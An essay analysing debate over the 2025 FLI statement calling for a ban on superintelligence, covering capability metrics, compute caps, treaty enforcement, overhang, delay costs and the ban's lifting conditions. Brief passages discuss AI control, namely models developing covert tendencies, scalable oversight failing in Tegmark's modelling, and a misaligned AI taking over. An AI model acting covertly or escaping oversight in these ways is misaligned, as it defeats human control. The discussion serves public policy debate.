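Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss "an excellent research tool" and was eager to collaborate on shared measures. But Kaplan thought a limit based on loss would not work well enough by itself. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to do things like solving science problems and writing code. A limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out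 of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) noted in summarizing Anthropic's reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

OpenAI's models show that capability can improve substantially with little change in pretraining loss. Lorica compared GPT-4o with o3, a later model that owed much of its improvement to reinforcement learning. Their pretraining loss was roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saw little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If labs had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could still have released GPT-5.2.

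A lab might also game the limit by making its model score worse without making it less useful. Larsen and colleagues gave the extreme example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle to decide whether a lab was cheating if it switched to predicting several tokens at once or changed how it split text into tokens.

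Even when nobody cheats, the way a lab splits text into tokens affects its model's score. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models predict a passage equally well and the values of −ln *p* add up to 100 for each. If one lab splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their models average 0.77 and 0.56 per token. If the limit were 0.7, only the second model would have crossed it. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and people at OpenAI quickly replied that adjusting for it was not hard and that they weren't making a specific proposal.

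This was in effect Tegmark's defence of the 2025 statement, that the details could wait. OpenAI staff could make it more easily because they had at least proposed a quantity, so critics could say exactly what was wrong with it. But the exchange also shows that specialists at a frontier lab may find an unfinished proposal worth supporting when they agree with its general direction.

The dispute supports the OpenAI employee's argument about drafting. The chief scientists of two leading labs both wanted a measure for pacing AI and had internal data that outsiders lack, yet they disagreed about whether a limit could be based on the most promising number. That number also would not have identified a superintelligence, since even Pachocki could not predict what a model with a given score could do.

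Larsen and colleagues agreed with much of the criticism but concluded that a perplexity limit would still help if frontier labs adopted it and a reasonable third party judged compliance. Pachocki had not named anyone to do this. Larsen and colleagues expected people to notice the worst gaming and tighten the standard over time.

Another option is to cap the computing power used to develop AI. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, preferred this approach and called restrictions on building overly capable models a fundamentally bad way to slow AI down. Regulators can count chips without defining superintelligence. But a cap low enough to prevent superintelligence would probably also restrict the training of ordinary models, and Mowshowitz had said the 2025 statement would not do that.

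## Could a ban be enforced, and could it make matters worse?

A cap on computing power is easier to write into law than a ban on superintelligence, but it works only if inspectors can find the computers. The OpenAI employee who called the 2025 statement vague also expected a ban to drive AI development into hiding. Other people who take the danger seriously worry that governments would never agree to a ban, that enforcing it would require a dangerously powerful authority, or that AI would advance suddenly when it ended.

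Some of them were discussing a broader demand than FLI's. In September 2025, Bagiński and Buteau (the organiser who writes as Ishual) published *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, which urged worried lab employees to speak out in favour of a ban on AGI. The arguments about a leap and about governments come from lab employees who replied in the comments, about a month before FLI released its statement. Their comments show how some people inside the labs think about bans, but not necessarily why anyone declined to sign FLI's statement.

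### Secrecy

The OpenAI employee called secret development by companies or nations "terrible for safety".

Frontier labs now announce their models, sell access to them and publish some of their safety tests. Outsiders can test the models and report problems. If this work became illegal, anyone who continued it would have to hide it, and outsiders might learn of a dangerous system only after it had done serious damage.

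This would be a particular loss to researchers who expect to learn from AI's mistakes. Barak, a member of OpenAI's alignment team, defended that expectation in the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), a post about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barak expects models to improve gradually, with failures that grow in size and that researchers can observe and correct. If models were developing a tendency to act covertly, it should become visible well before they were able to take over. Critics replied that nobody can test how an AI behaves when it really could take over without giving it the chance. Barak was not discussing secrecy, but if he is right about how researchers will learn, a ban that hid the failures would cost them their best evidence. (An OpenAI commenter under the September post, probably Barak, opposed a ban or pause and promised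 to explain why in a review of the same book.)

How much development would continue in secret depends on who wanted to continue. A company would struggle to hide a frontier training run from its own government, because the run would need thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and a large staff. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that a government which seriously tries to enforce a law against an activity usually deters most of it. Governments already forbid some research, such as work on chemical and biological weapons.

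Governments themselves are harder to police. Carlsmith pointed to the Soviet Union, which was able to run a huge biological weapons programme at many sites for years because the international convention against it had no effective means of verification. An AI treaty without inspections could fail in the same way, and the countries that kept to it would fall behind.

But a race to superintelligence can also lead to secrecy. Labs already guard their methods from competitors, and governments may start hiding their projects once they understand how superintelligence would affect their power. The employee's objection, though strong against a ban with no inspections, is much weaker against one that lets each side check on the other.

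### A detailed proposal

The most detailed proposal for such a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Soares and Yudkowsky work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cited the 2025 statement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) and described what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice. Their proposal goes further than the statement because they wanted to stop AI progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

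The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. Other countries would join over time. The main limits would apply to training, which Scher and colleagues measure in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a training run uses.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
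| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research towards more capable general AI | Prohibited |
| Running existing models, or building narrow tools such as self-driving cars | Allowed |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the 16 would need a week to complete a run of 10²² FLOP and two years to complete one of 10²⁴. Somebody could therefore carry out a run at the small end of the monitored range in an unregistered cluster without anyone noticing, but a prohibited run would take far too long unless they secretly linked many clusters.

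Verification starts with finding the chips that already exist. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and surprise inspections. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues rejected voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

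Once the coalition knows where the chips are, it has to check how they are being used. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to tell whether a data centre was running an existing model or training a new one. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips could do some of this monitoring and allow a wider range of safe uses.

If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, or a member broke the rules, the coalition would begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions. It could then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues compare such disruption to past interventions against countries that violated arms-control agreements. It could presumably include sabotage or military strikes.

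The proposal largely answers the complaint that nobody could turn the statement into rules, since a lab can calculate how many operations a training run will take before starting it. But like any low cap on computing power, it would also restrict ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit.

### Better algorithms

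Counting chips is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a run of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP would achieve what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves now. The agreement would not monitor a run of that size. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to one within about two and a half years. Eventually it would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

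Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a ban could suddenly make the limits far too loose.

That is why the agreement also prohibits some research. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research and would keep the prohibition as narrow as possible. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done banned research.

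Carlsmith is more doubtful about detecting secret work on algorithms than about any other part of enforcing a ban. One country might confirm that another has no secret data centres, but it could hardly be sure that a few hundred researchers weren't working on algorithms. Surveillance strong enough to rule that out would be frightening. And if each government expects its rivals to keep working on algorithms, each has a reason to continue in secret, even if they all believe the race could kill everyone.

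Carlsmith used an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months. If the leading developer paused, a rival with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate's error range is five to 14 months, so the rival with a tenth of the computing power could take anywhere from about 17 months to almost four years. Progress would probably slow during a ban, because fewer people would be working on it, with less computing power for experiments.

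On balance, Carlsmith thought a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer. But he thought algorithms might make a pause of several decades impossible. Scher and colleagues want to be able to sustain a pause for decades if necessary. A researcher could therefore believe that a ban would work for five years and still refuse to endorse one with no end date.

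Delay makes the proposal harder to carry out. Scher and colleagues thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at the time of writing, but warned that controlling training would no longer be enough once AI could do much of the work of developing AI. Governments would then also have to control how people run existing models, which is more intrusive. Companies were already saying that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code, and that share has since grown.

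### Who would control the controllers?

Dean Ball's main objection was that stopping superintelligence would take a "global organization with essentially unchecked power", in words quoted by thezvi. Ball was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and not an AI safety researcher, when he later debated Tegmark on the podcast Doom Debates in November 2025. Shapira hosted the debate.

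The argument is that one determined country could defeat a ban, so the enforcer would need the power to stop every country, including those with nuclear weapons. Scientists might also need to study powerful AI before they could agree to lift the ban. If only the enforcer, or a project it controlled, could do that research, the enforcer would have both the most powerful AI and the authority to forbid everyone else's.

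Carlsmith shares much of this worry and calls concentration of power the most salient way restraint could do more harm than good. But he disagrees that restraint always leads to it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers can compete under its rules. A national AI regulator could work the same way. Companies would submit evidence that their next model was safe, and officials with no stake in the race would decide whether they could go ahead.

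This becomes difficult when rival countries try to do it together. Suppose the United States has to show an international regulator how a new model works to get it approved. If some of the regulator's staff are Chinese, or might secretly be working for China, the US government will expect its methods to reach Beijing, where they could help a hidden project. The two countries could share everything, but the one in the lead would hate to give up its advantage. They could merge all advanced development into one international project, but that would create the concentration of power that Ball feared. They could also approve nothing, but then the ban would have no planned end.

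Carlsmith worried most about plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, uses AI to gain military supremacy and then imposes restraint on everyone else. He also worried about the opposite failure, in which democracies slow down and authoritarian states catch up or take the lead. He thought people in AI safety had been too reluctant to admit that this trade-off might be real.

Several people replied to Ball that these were not the only options. Simeon, whose response Mowshowitz summarised on thezvi, pointed out that countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe without giving anyone centralised power. He thought the arrangement Ball imagined concentrated far more power than was needed for the same level of safety. Mowshowitz also argued that people could oppose building superintelligence as soon as it becomes possible without endorsing a world authority.

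Human cloning and CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, illustrate these replies. Many countries ban reproductive cloning under their own laws, without a global police force to enforce the bans. Governments phased out CFCs under a treaty that each of them enforced at home. Other examples include technologies that had looked strategically valuable and almost inevitable. People may underestimate how often technologies are held back, because those that nobody deployed are hard to study.

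These cases show that a ban need not involve a world government, but superintelligence would be harder to ban. A cloned child gives a country no military advantage. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and scientists can detect illegal production by measuring the gases in the air, whereas an algorithm leaves no such trace. Regulation could also come too late. *It’s Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, by alont, lists CFCs among the inventions that did enormous preventable damage before they were regulated. A superintelligence that did comparable damage might leave no one able to regulate it.

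In response to the worry about power, Scher and colleagues conceded that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. But they thought that without a ban, if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from keeping power permanently. They argued that a ban would give societies time to set up checks first.

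It's a good reply to anyone who treats the current race as the safe option, but it does less to show that their own agreement is safe. They proposed to limit the enforcers' powers with multilateral oversight, narrow mandates and transparency. But the governing council would start with just two governments, one of them authoritarian, and they wanted to keep it small so that it could change the rules quickly. Carlsmith suggested dividing oversight among several independent bodies and making their powers expire unless renewed. Such limits would help, but limits strict enough to make an enforcer safe might also leave it unable to stop a great power.

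Some forms of restraint don't need a central authority. Carlsmith discussed a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which countries deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. He thought this arrangement looked dangerously unstable, partly because it would fail as soon as one country learned to protect its data centres.

### Compute overhang

In a comment on the September post, an OpenAI employee who worked on making AI more capable objected that a ban or pause would create a compute overhang. Factories would keep producing chips during the ban, so labs could suddenly train much larger models when it ended.

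Suppose the largest training run labs can afford grows fourfold each year, a rate invented for illustration. Over three years without a ban, labs would train models with 4, 16 and then 64 times as much computing power as today's largest, and could study each one before building the next. If governments banned larger runs for three years and then lifted the ban overnight, labs could go straight to the model with 64 times as much. They would have had more time to prepare, but no experience with the models in between.

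The safety researcher Rohin Shah had earlier made the related argument on LessWrong that if hardware and algorithms keep improving while frontier development is on hold, a misaligned AI that arrives later will be able to take over more easily.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out when a limit on training would lead to unusually fast progress later. Either the limit must end suddenly or someone must evade it, and progress must then be able to largely catch up to where it would have been. A government could avoid a sudden end by raising the limit in steps. Progress might not fully catch up, since chipmakers would have less reason to expand if nobody could train large models. But people would still want chips to run existing models, so chip production would continue.

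FLI's condition of scientific consensus also offers some protection, because scientists would be unlikely to agree to a sudden jump in capability without preparation. The overhang would be most dangerous if the ban collapsed or somebody secretly broke it, so the overhang argument is largely about enforcement.

Scher and colleagues' agreement is vulnerable because it lets people keep their chips. They acknowledged that a country that abandoned the agreement might be able to build superintelligence before anyone could intervene. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would also lose the use of today's AI. Scher and colleagues chose to let people keep the chips as a compromise.

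Other designs might leave less of an overhang. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues that six-month pauses in training have significant drawbacks. It recommends limiting the computing power that companies use for research and development, which would also slow improvements in algorithms. An Anthropic employee who worked on capabilities was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be better than the current course, and 80% confident if it began later. But the employee was much more pessimistic about a moratorium that did not also cover improvements in hardware and algorithms.

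Some people worry that a ban would never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that society might, in practice, impose a lasting ban on AI, and gives examples of technologies that may stay banned unless the bans become impossible to enforce. A sceptic can reasonably worry both that a ban would last too long and that it would collapse too soon, since nobody knows in advance which would happen.

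The OpenAI employee who raised the overhang also had other reasons for opposing a ban on AI or AGI, including that people would miss out on its benefits. But the employee called dangerous superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity and would "happily support" banning it in advance, which is close to what FLI proposed a month later. The employee may have signed FLI's statement, or may have found that its definition covered superintelligence that wasn't dangerous.

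### The cost of waiting

Even a ban that everyone obeyed would have a downside if safe superintelligence could cure diseases or prevent other disasters. Carlsmith estimated how much a year of delay would have to improve safety to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He also assumed a 0.1% annual chance of a catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as an engineered pandemic, that would destroy humanity's future.

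Suppose that safe superintelligence would remove both risks completely. A year's delay would then be worth it if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today as against future generations. If the risk started at 20% and safety research lowered it to 17% in the first year, waiting would easily pay off. If it fell from 2% to 1.95% in a later year, the delay would cost more than it gained. (The 20% and 2% are only examples.)

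Carlsmith thought the calculation favoured several years of restraint, though perhaps not decades. He compared it with work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counted only the interests of people alive now and found that even a perfectly run slowdown should usually last no more than a few years. Bostrom argued that the starting risk matters less than how fast it falls, so even a 99% chance of disaster does not justify waiting if waiting barely reduces that chance.

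These numbers are guesses, and the background risk could rise during a ban if AI made biological weapons easier to develop. But someone who accepts numbers like these can be very afraid of superintelligence and still refuse to support a ban that might last decades.

### Political feasibility

Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team that studies how AI models work internally, replied to Bagiński and Buteau that a ban seemed nice in theory but was not "remotely politically tractable". Nanda thought that even with some important supporters, governments of realistic competence would probably implement it badly. Any policy Nanda campaigned for would be one more likely to happen. Nanda also didn't think alignment was so hard that every plan based on current AI methods was doomed.

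Carlsmith believes that many people concerned about AI safety are sceptical of restraint mainly because they think something like "that will never work". Scher and colleagues partly agree, writing that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. They estimate that a ban in the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

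People often compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thought it might be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

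Suppose a world led by your country has a value of 1, a world led by your rival has a value of *v*, and extinction has a value of 0. If neither of you rushes, the outcome is worth halfway between 1 and *v*, and if you rush, you reach superintelligence first. Against a rival who rushes, you get 0.5 by rushing and only 0.4*v* by holding back, so rushing is better. Against a rival who holds back, you still get 0.5 by rushing, but you get 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 by holding back. Holding back is then better whenever *v* is greater than one ninth, so racing alone makes sense only if you consider a world led by your rival almost worthless.

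In this example, racing or stopping can be the right choice for both countries, depending on what each expects the other to do. Telling everyone that a ban is impossible therefore makes a ban less likely. But Carlsmith warned that the model fails if a government doesn't believe in the danger, since that government will race whatever the other does. Governments today may well not believe in it, so they would have to be persuaded of the risk before any treaty.

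Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the 2025 statement, says China's president, Xi Jinping, personally asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Harris, whom thezvi quoted, offered this as a reason for hope. It's some evidence that the two countries can agree when they both see a threat to their survival, but neither wants AI in charge of its missiles, so this is much easier to agree on than giving up the lead in the technology.

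Politics can also change quickly. Carlsmith expected the dangers of AI to become harder to deny as it grew more powerful, and borrowed Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison to the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium was not campaigning for one in 2025, but wanted to be ready to push for it if there was a warning shot or much more public support. In July 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees took a similar position when they asked for tools to slow automated AI research if that became necessary.

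Soares replied to Nanda that the case for speaking out holds whether or not a ban is feasible. Safety researchers who believe the world would be better off stopping can help governments understand the danger by saying so, Soares argued, and those governments should then respond at least somewhat more sensibly, even without a treaty. Soares worried that politicians look to the labs for signs of alarm, see none, and conclude that there is no emergency.

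Carlsmith supported serious work on restraint, including its most ambitious forms, but rejected the view that the safety community should give up technical research to campaign for a ban. The choice depends on how much good an extra hour of effort does, and a campaign with a small chance of success can still be worth some time.

Signing the 2025 statement took only a few minutes, so the argument about wasted effort applies much more strongly to spending a career campaigning for a ban than to signing. Nanda's further reason for keeping quiet was that speaking out could reduce safety staff's influence with lab leaders.

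## Were the conditions for lifting the ban acceptable?

The ban in the Future of Life Institute's statement would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Some people who took the danger seriously objected to one of these conditions. Others thought the two together were too easy to meet, though at least two people in this second group signed anyway.

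### Scientific consensus

FLI didn't specify whose agreement would count toward a scientific consensus. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the podcast debate of November 2025, Tegmark suggested that independent experts weigh the benefits and harms of powerful AI systems, as they do for medicines. He ruled out anyone with money at stake or a job at one of the AI companies. Without this rule, companies could help create a consensus by hiring people who agreed with them. But the rule would also exclude the safety staff of every frontier lab, who often see the strongest models first, so the consensus would lack some of the best-informed people.

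It is also unclear how broad the consensus would have to be. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Even if "broad" means only most researchers, the other 62% don't establish a consensus, because a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% hardly thinks that superintelligence is safe. If "broad" means nearly everyone, much of the field would have to change its mind.

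Because FLI required a scientific consensus that superintelligence "will" be developed safely, not just that it "can" be, scientists would have to judge the developers as well as their methods. A company in a hurry can skip steps in a sound safety method, and knowing a lot about machine learning doesn't help much in predicting whether it will.

In the debate, Tegmark defended a milder proposal, in which each company would have to persuade the experts that its own system met safety standards, much as drug companies do. Ball said that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark replied that it was "very much inspired by how we do it for other tech". Approving one system from one careful company is much easier than reaching a consensus to end the ban for everybody, because that consensus has to cover the careless companies too.

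### Showing safety in advance

Ball doubted that anyone could establish whether superintelligence is safe without building it, or at least large parts of it, and studying it in a constrained setting. The clause he called "until proven safe" on thezvi therefore troubled him more than a flat ban would have. This surprised Kokotajlo.

The statement doesn't contain the word "proven", although the Future of Life Institute used it to summarise a poll result that 64% opposed development for now. Ball argued that most regulators don't ask companies to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration checks specific claims about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of the turbines, rather than requiring proof that the plane will never crash. Simeon, another participant in the online argument, thought that developers could prove safety before building. Mowshowitz thought that nobody could ever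 prove a superintelligence safe, and that people should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things.

Mowshowitz interpreted the statement to mean that scientists would need a believable estimate of the risk before anyone built the system. Tegmark gave the example of nuclear power, where a company can't start construction until it has calculated that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years. This is a better comparison than medicines, because a drug company can make a new drug and test it on volunteers before it has approval to sell it. But reactor engineers can rely on well-understood physics and long records of how pumps and valves fail, and nobody has such records for superintelligence.

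Tegmark had tried a calculation of this kind with three graduate students at MIT. They modelled recursive scalable oversight, a popular plan for controlling superintelligence in which people use weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones in a series of steps. By his account, control failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. This shows that people can do quantitative work on the question before superintelligence exists. But a rough model is more useful for refusing permission than for granting it. A regulator would refuse permission whether the true failure rate were 92% or 60%, but would need a far more accurate model to approve a system with a 0.01% risk.

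Ball added that it is hard to say what a company should have to show about a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark would have been happy to start by requiring only a good quantitative case that the system won't overthrow the US government.

Ball is probably right that some of the evidence of safety would have to come from models more capable than today's. But this is a weak argument for going ahead without a ban, because if nobody can tell beforehand whether a superintelligence is safe, the companies racing to build one can't either.

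### Public buy-in

The LessWrong commenter who would have signed the statement without its second condition had become sceptical of direct democracy after decades in California, where voters decide many laws directly, and also cited Brexit. The commenter thought that people instinctively dislike free speech, immigration and free markets, and that societies have them because elites with a better understanding took a strong stance. The commenter believed the world would be "massively worse off" if governments had only ever done what people wanted, but still wanted leaders to understand people's fears and respond to them.

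One reply is that the statement doesn't require a vote, because an elected legislature could express public support, as it does for most laws. The commenter accepted this but thought a poll or a vote was the most likely way to find out whether people wanted superintelligence. That seems a fair guess, given that FLI published a poll alongside the statement. About 30% of the Americans polled said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, so support could not go much above 70% unless some of them changed their minds.

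Ball similarly worried that people might block a useful system for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. He imagined a panel of union representatives and other stakeholders voting against a new model because it might eliminate jobs, even if nobody thought it would take over the world. He told the podcast host Wiblin that a democratic government is meant to react to what people want, but he said in the debate that America's founders distrusted "raw democratic impulse" and balanced it with deliberative bodies. He wouldn't worry about the results if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over, though he wouldn't support such a law either.

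Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He had spoken to many of the first signatories and found they had different reasons for signing. Mike Mullen, the retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw losing control of AI as a threat to national security, while religious leaders worried about human dignity. Some signatories feared that workers would end up dependent on handouts.

The public could therefore refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. A researcher who worries mainly about extinction may see this second condition as a drawback with little benefit, but it may matter more than the first to someone who worries about losing their livelihood or about a few companies gaining enormous power.

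The democratic case for the condition is that superintelligence would endanger people who had no say in building it. In *The perpetual technological cage*, a signer argued that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks but not the gains. Hardin complained that technology companies were going ahead without "broad public consent". A patient can usually refuse a new medicine, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence. Even strong public support would not fully answer this complaint, because a majority would still be accepting the risk on behalf of a minority, and Americans might be accepting it on behalf of the rest of the world.

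A country can later reverse restrictions on trade or immigration, the commenter's examples, but if an elite wrongly goes ahead with an unsafe superintelligence, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. If the public instead wrongly rejects a safe one, governments can ask again in five years, and the harm is the delay.

But the public could also support building superintelligence when it isn't safe. A company could win strong public support with a good advertising campaign, without making the technology any safer. The second condition therefore gives little protection against an accident unless the first one is also met.

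### A permanent ban in practice

One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions. The reader argued that fire, the printing press, cars and mobile phones had all caused moral panics, so the statement looked like an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever, or until a secret military project or China built superintelligence anyway. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for debaters, similarly concludes that if nobody can clearly meet either condition, the ban lasts until its opponents persuade people to relax the conditions.

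Tegmark answered such historical comparisons by saying that most technologies weren't dangerous enough to need conditions like these. People could invent fire before fire codes and cars before seat belts. He put superintelligence in the same group as hydrogen bombs, where one mistake would be too many. This is a good reason to treat AI differently from mobile phones, but it doesn't show that AI developers could ever meet the conditions.

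Ishual and a co-author had addressed a similar complaint in *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, which defended an earlier text that didn't mention lifting the ban. They argued that every ban already has a default way to end, in which scientists come to agree that it is no longer needed, grassroots support for repeal grows, and somebody makes the case successfully. If so, FLI's two conditions mostly describe what would happen anyway. A later legislature could also change the law whatever the statement said.

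The two authors conceded that bans can outlast the reasons for them, citing nuclear power and drug regulation. But they thought that if scientists never became confident enough to lift a ban on superintelligence, this would suggest that the problem was too hard and the ban was right. This argument is reasonable for the first condition but doesn't work for the second, because the public could go on refusing long after the scientists were satisfied.

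They also thought that only a long delay to superintelligence would be worse than even one extra percentage point of extinction risk. By Carlsmith's estimate of how much a year's delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile, avoiding one percentage point would justify waiting only one to ten years, so a needless delay of decades would be worse than the extra point of risk.

### Conditions that were too weak

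One signer, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hesitated because the conditions seemed too permissive. Benson-Tilsen wanted laws, treaties, social norms and professional rules to stop people from building superhuman AI, but signed anyway, writing in a comment beside the signature, "I technically agree with the statement as worded."

The statement would keep the ban in place until scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public supported building it, but it doesn't commit anyone to lifting the ban then. Someone who wants a third condition, such as a mathematical proof of safety, could therefore sign without contradicting themselves. This isn't true of someone who would drop a condition, such as the LessWrong commenter who would lift the ban once scientists agreed, even if the public still objected.

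Nate Soares had doubts about both conditions and signed too. In a comment for FLI, Soares wrote that scientific consensus is not enough, just as agreement among alchemists in the year 1100 would not have guaranteed a potion of immortality. Soares also wrote that progress "shouldn't be subjected to a public veto" and that leaders might have to take bold action without public support. It isn't clear whether the bold action meant building superintelligence or stopping it. Soares shared some of the commenter's dislike of the second condition, but still thought the public was right to object to the race.

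The option to add a comment helps explain why Soares could sign. A signature alone would have suggested that he supported a public veto, and his comment corrected that for anyone who read it. Ishual encouraged others to sign with a comment too, and drafted one for libertarians who usually object to waiting for public approval. But the commenter who did not sign could also have signed with a 600-character comment, so something else must have mattered too.

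Whether each researcher found the conditions acceptable probably depended on how bad they thought the alternative was. One forum user described people who would prefer to wait until superintelligence is safe, but would rather build it at any time, while trying to make it safe, than never build it. Suppose such a person gives a value of 1 to a safe superintelligence after a ban, 0.6 to the current race and 0.2 to a world that never builds one. If the chance that the ban becomes permanent is *q*, the ban is worth 1 − 0.8*q*. It beats the race only if *q* is below 50%, so this person needs to believe that the conditions can probably be met. Someone who gives the race a value of 0.1 and keeps the other values the same prefers the ban even if it is certain to last forever.

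These numbers are invented, but Soares called the race "suicidal", which implies a value close to zero. On that view, a badly chosen condition for ending the ban is a minor flaw. The commenter didn't say how likely disaster was, and had been willing to call preventing extinction from AI a global priority. Someone can believe that and still think the race is likely enough to turn out well that the terms for ending a ban matter a great deal. Such a person could sign and explain the disagreement in a comment, but FLI would still count the signature towards a demand that included the public's veto.

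## Would signing have cost the safety field allies and influence?

Neel Nanda's worry about losing influence with lab leaders applies to the whole field as well as to lab staff. A safety technique protects people only if the companies that train the strongest models use it, and outside researchers often need those companies for access to the models. Researchers also want officials to take their advice. If calling for a ban makes lab leaders treat safety researchers as opponents, or makes officials treat them as extremists, signing could leave a researcher less able to reduce the danger, even if the ban is a good idea.

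Some people in the field think there is less to lose. One group of writers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that safety advocates should treat AI developers as ordinary profit-seeking corporations. They noted that Google had fully absorbed DeepMind, leaving less hope that DeepMind would act independently. If companies adopt safety measures only when laws, customers or competitors give them a reason to, goodwill between researchers and executives has little effect on company decisions.

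### Tegmark's two camps

Soon after FLI released the statement, its president, Max Tegmark, asked LessWrong readers which side of the AI safety community they were on. He described one side as wanting to "race to superintelligence safely". People on this side consider superintelligence inevitable because of market competition, weak regulation or China, so they want their own company or country to build it first. People on the other side oppose racing at all, because they expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable or to lead to tyranny, human powerlessness or extinction. He thought the first group usually prefers voluntary commitments by companies, while the second usually wants binding standards like those for medicines and aircraft.

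Tegmark wrote that most people, including top decision-makers, knew only of a cruder division between those for AI and those against it, and that a key goal of the 2025 statement was to make them aware of the split within the safety field. The lab heads who had signed the 2023 extinction statement did not sign the 2025 one. So researchers who feared that the 2025 statement would split the field had understood its purpose, though Tegmark would say that it only exposed an existing split.

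Several readers thought the disagreement was real but disliked asking people which side they are on, which encourages them to defend a group instead of examining a belief. One reader saw the field as a lot of people confused by a complicated subject, most of whom could still change their minds, and thought Tegmark was turning them into two hostile groups. The same reader argued that people who favour caution would do better in a discussion than in a fight, because they have the better arguments but are a minority. The reader was only partly right about their numbers. They are a minority among the people who run and fund AI companies, but in FLI's own poll most Americans were wary of superhuman AI.

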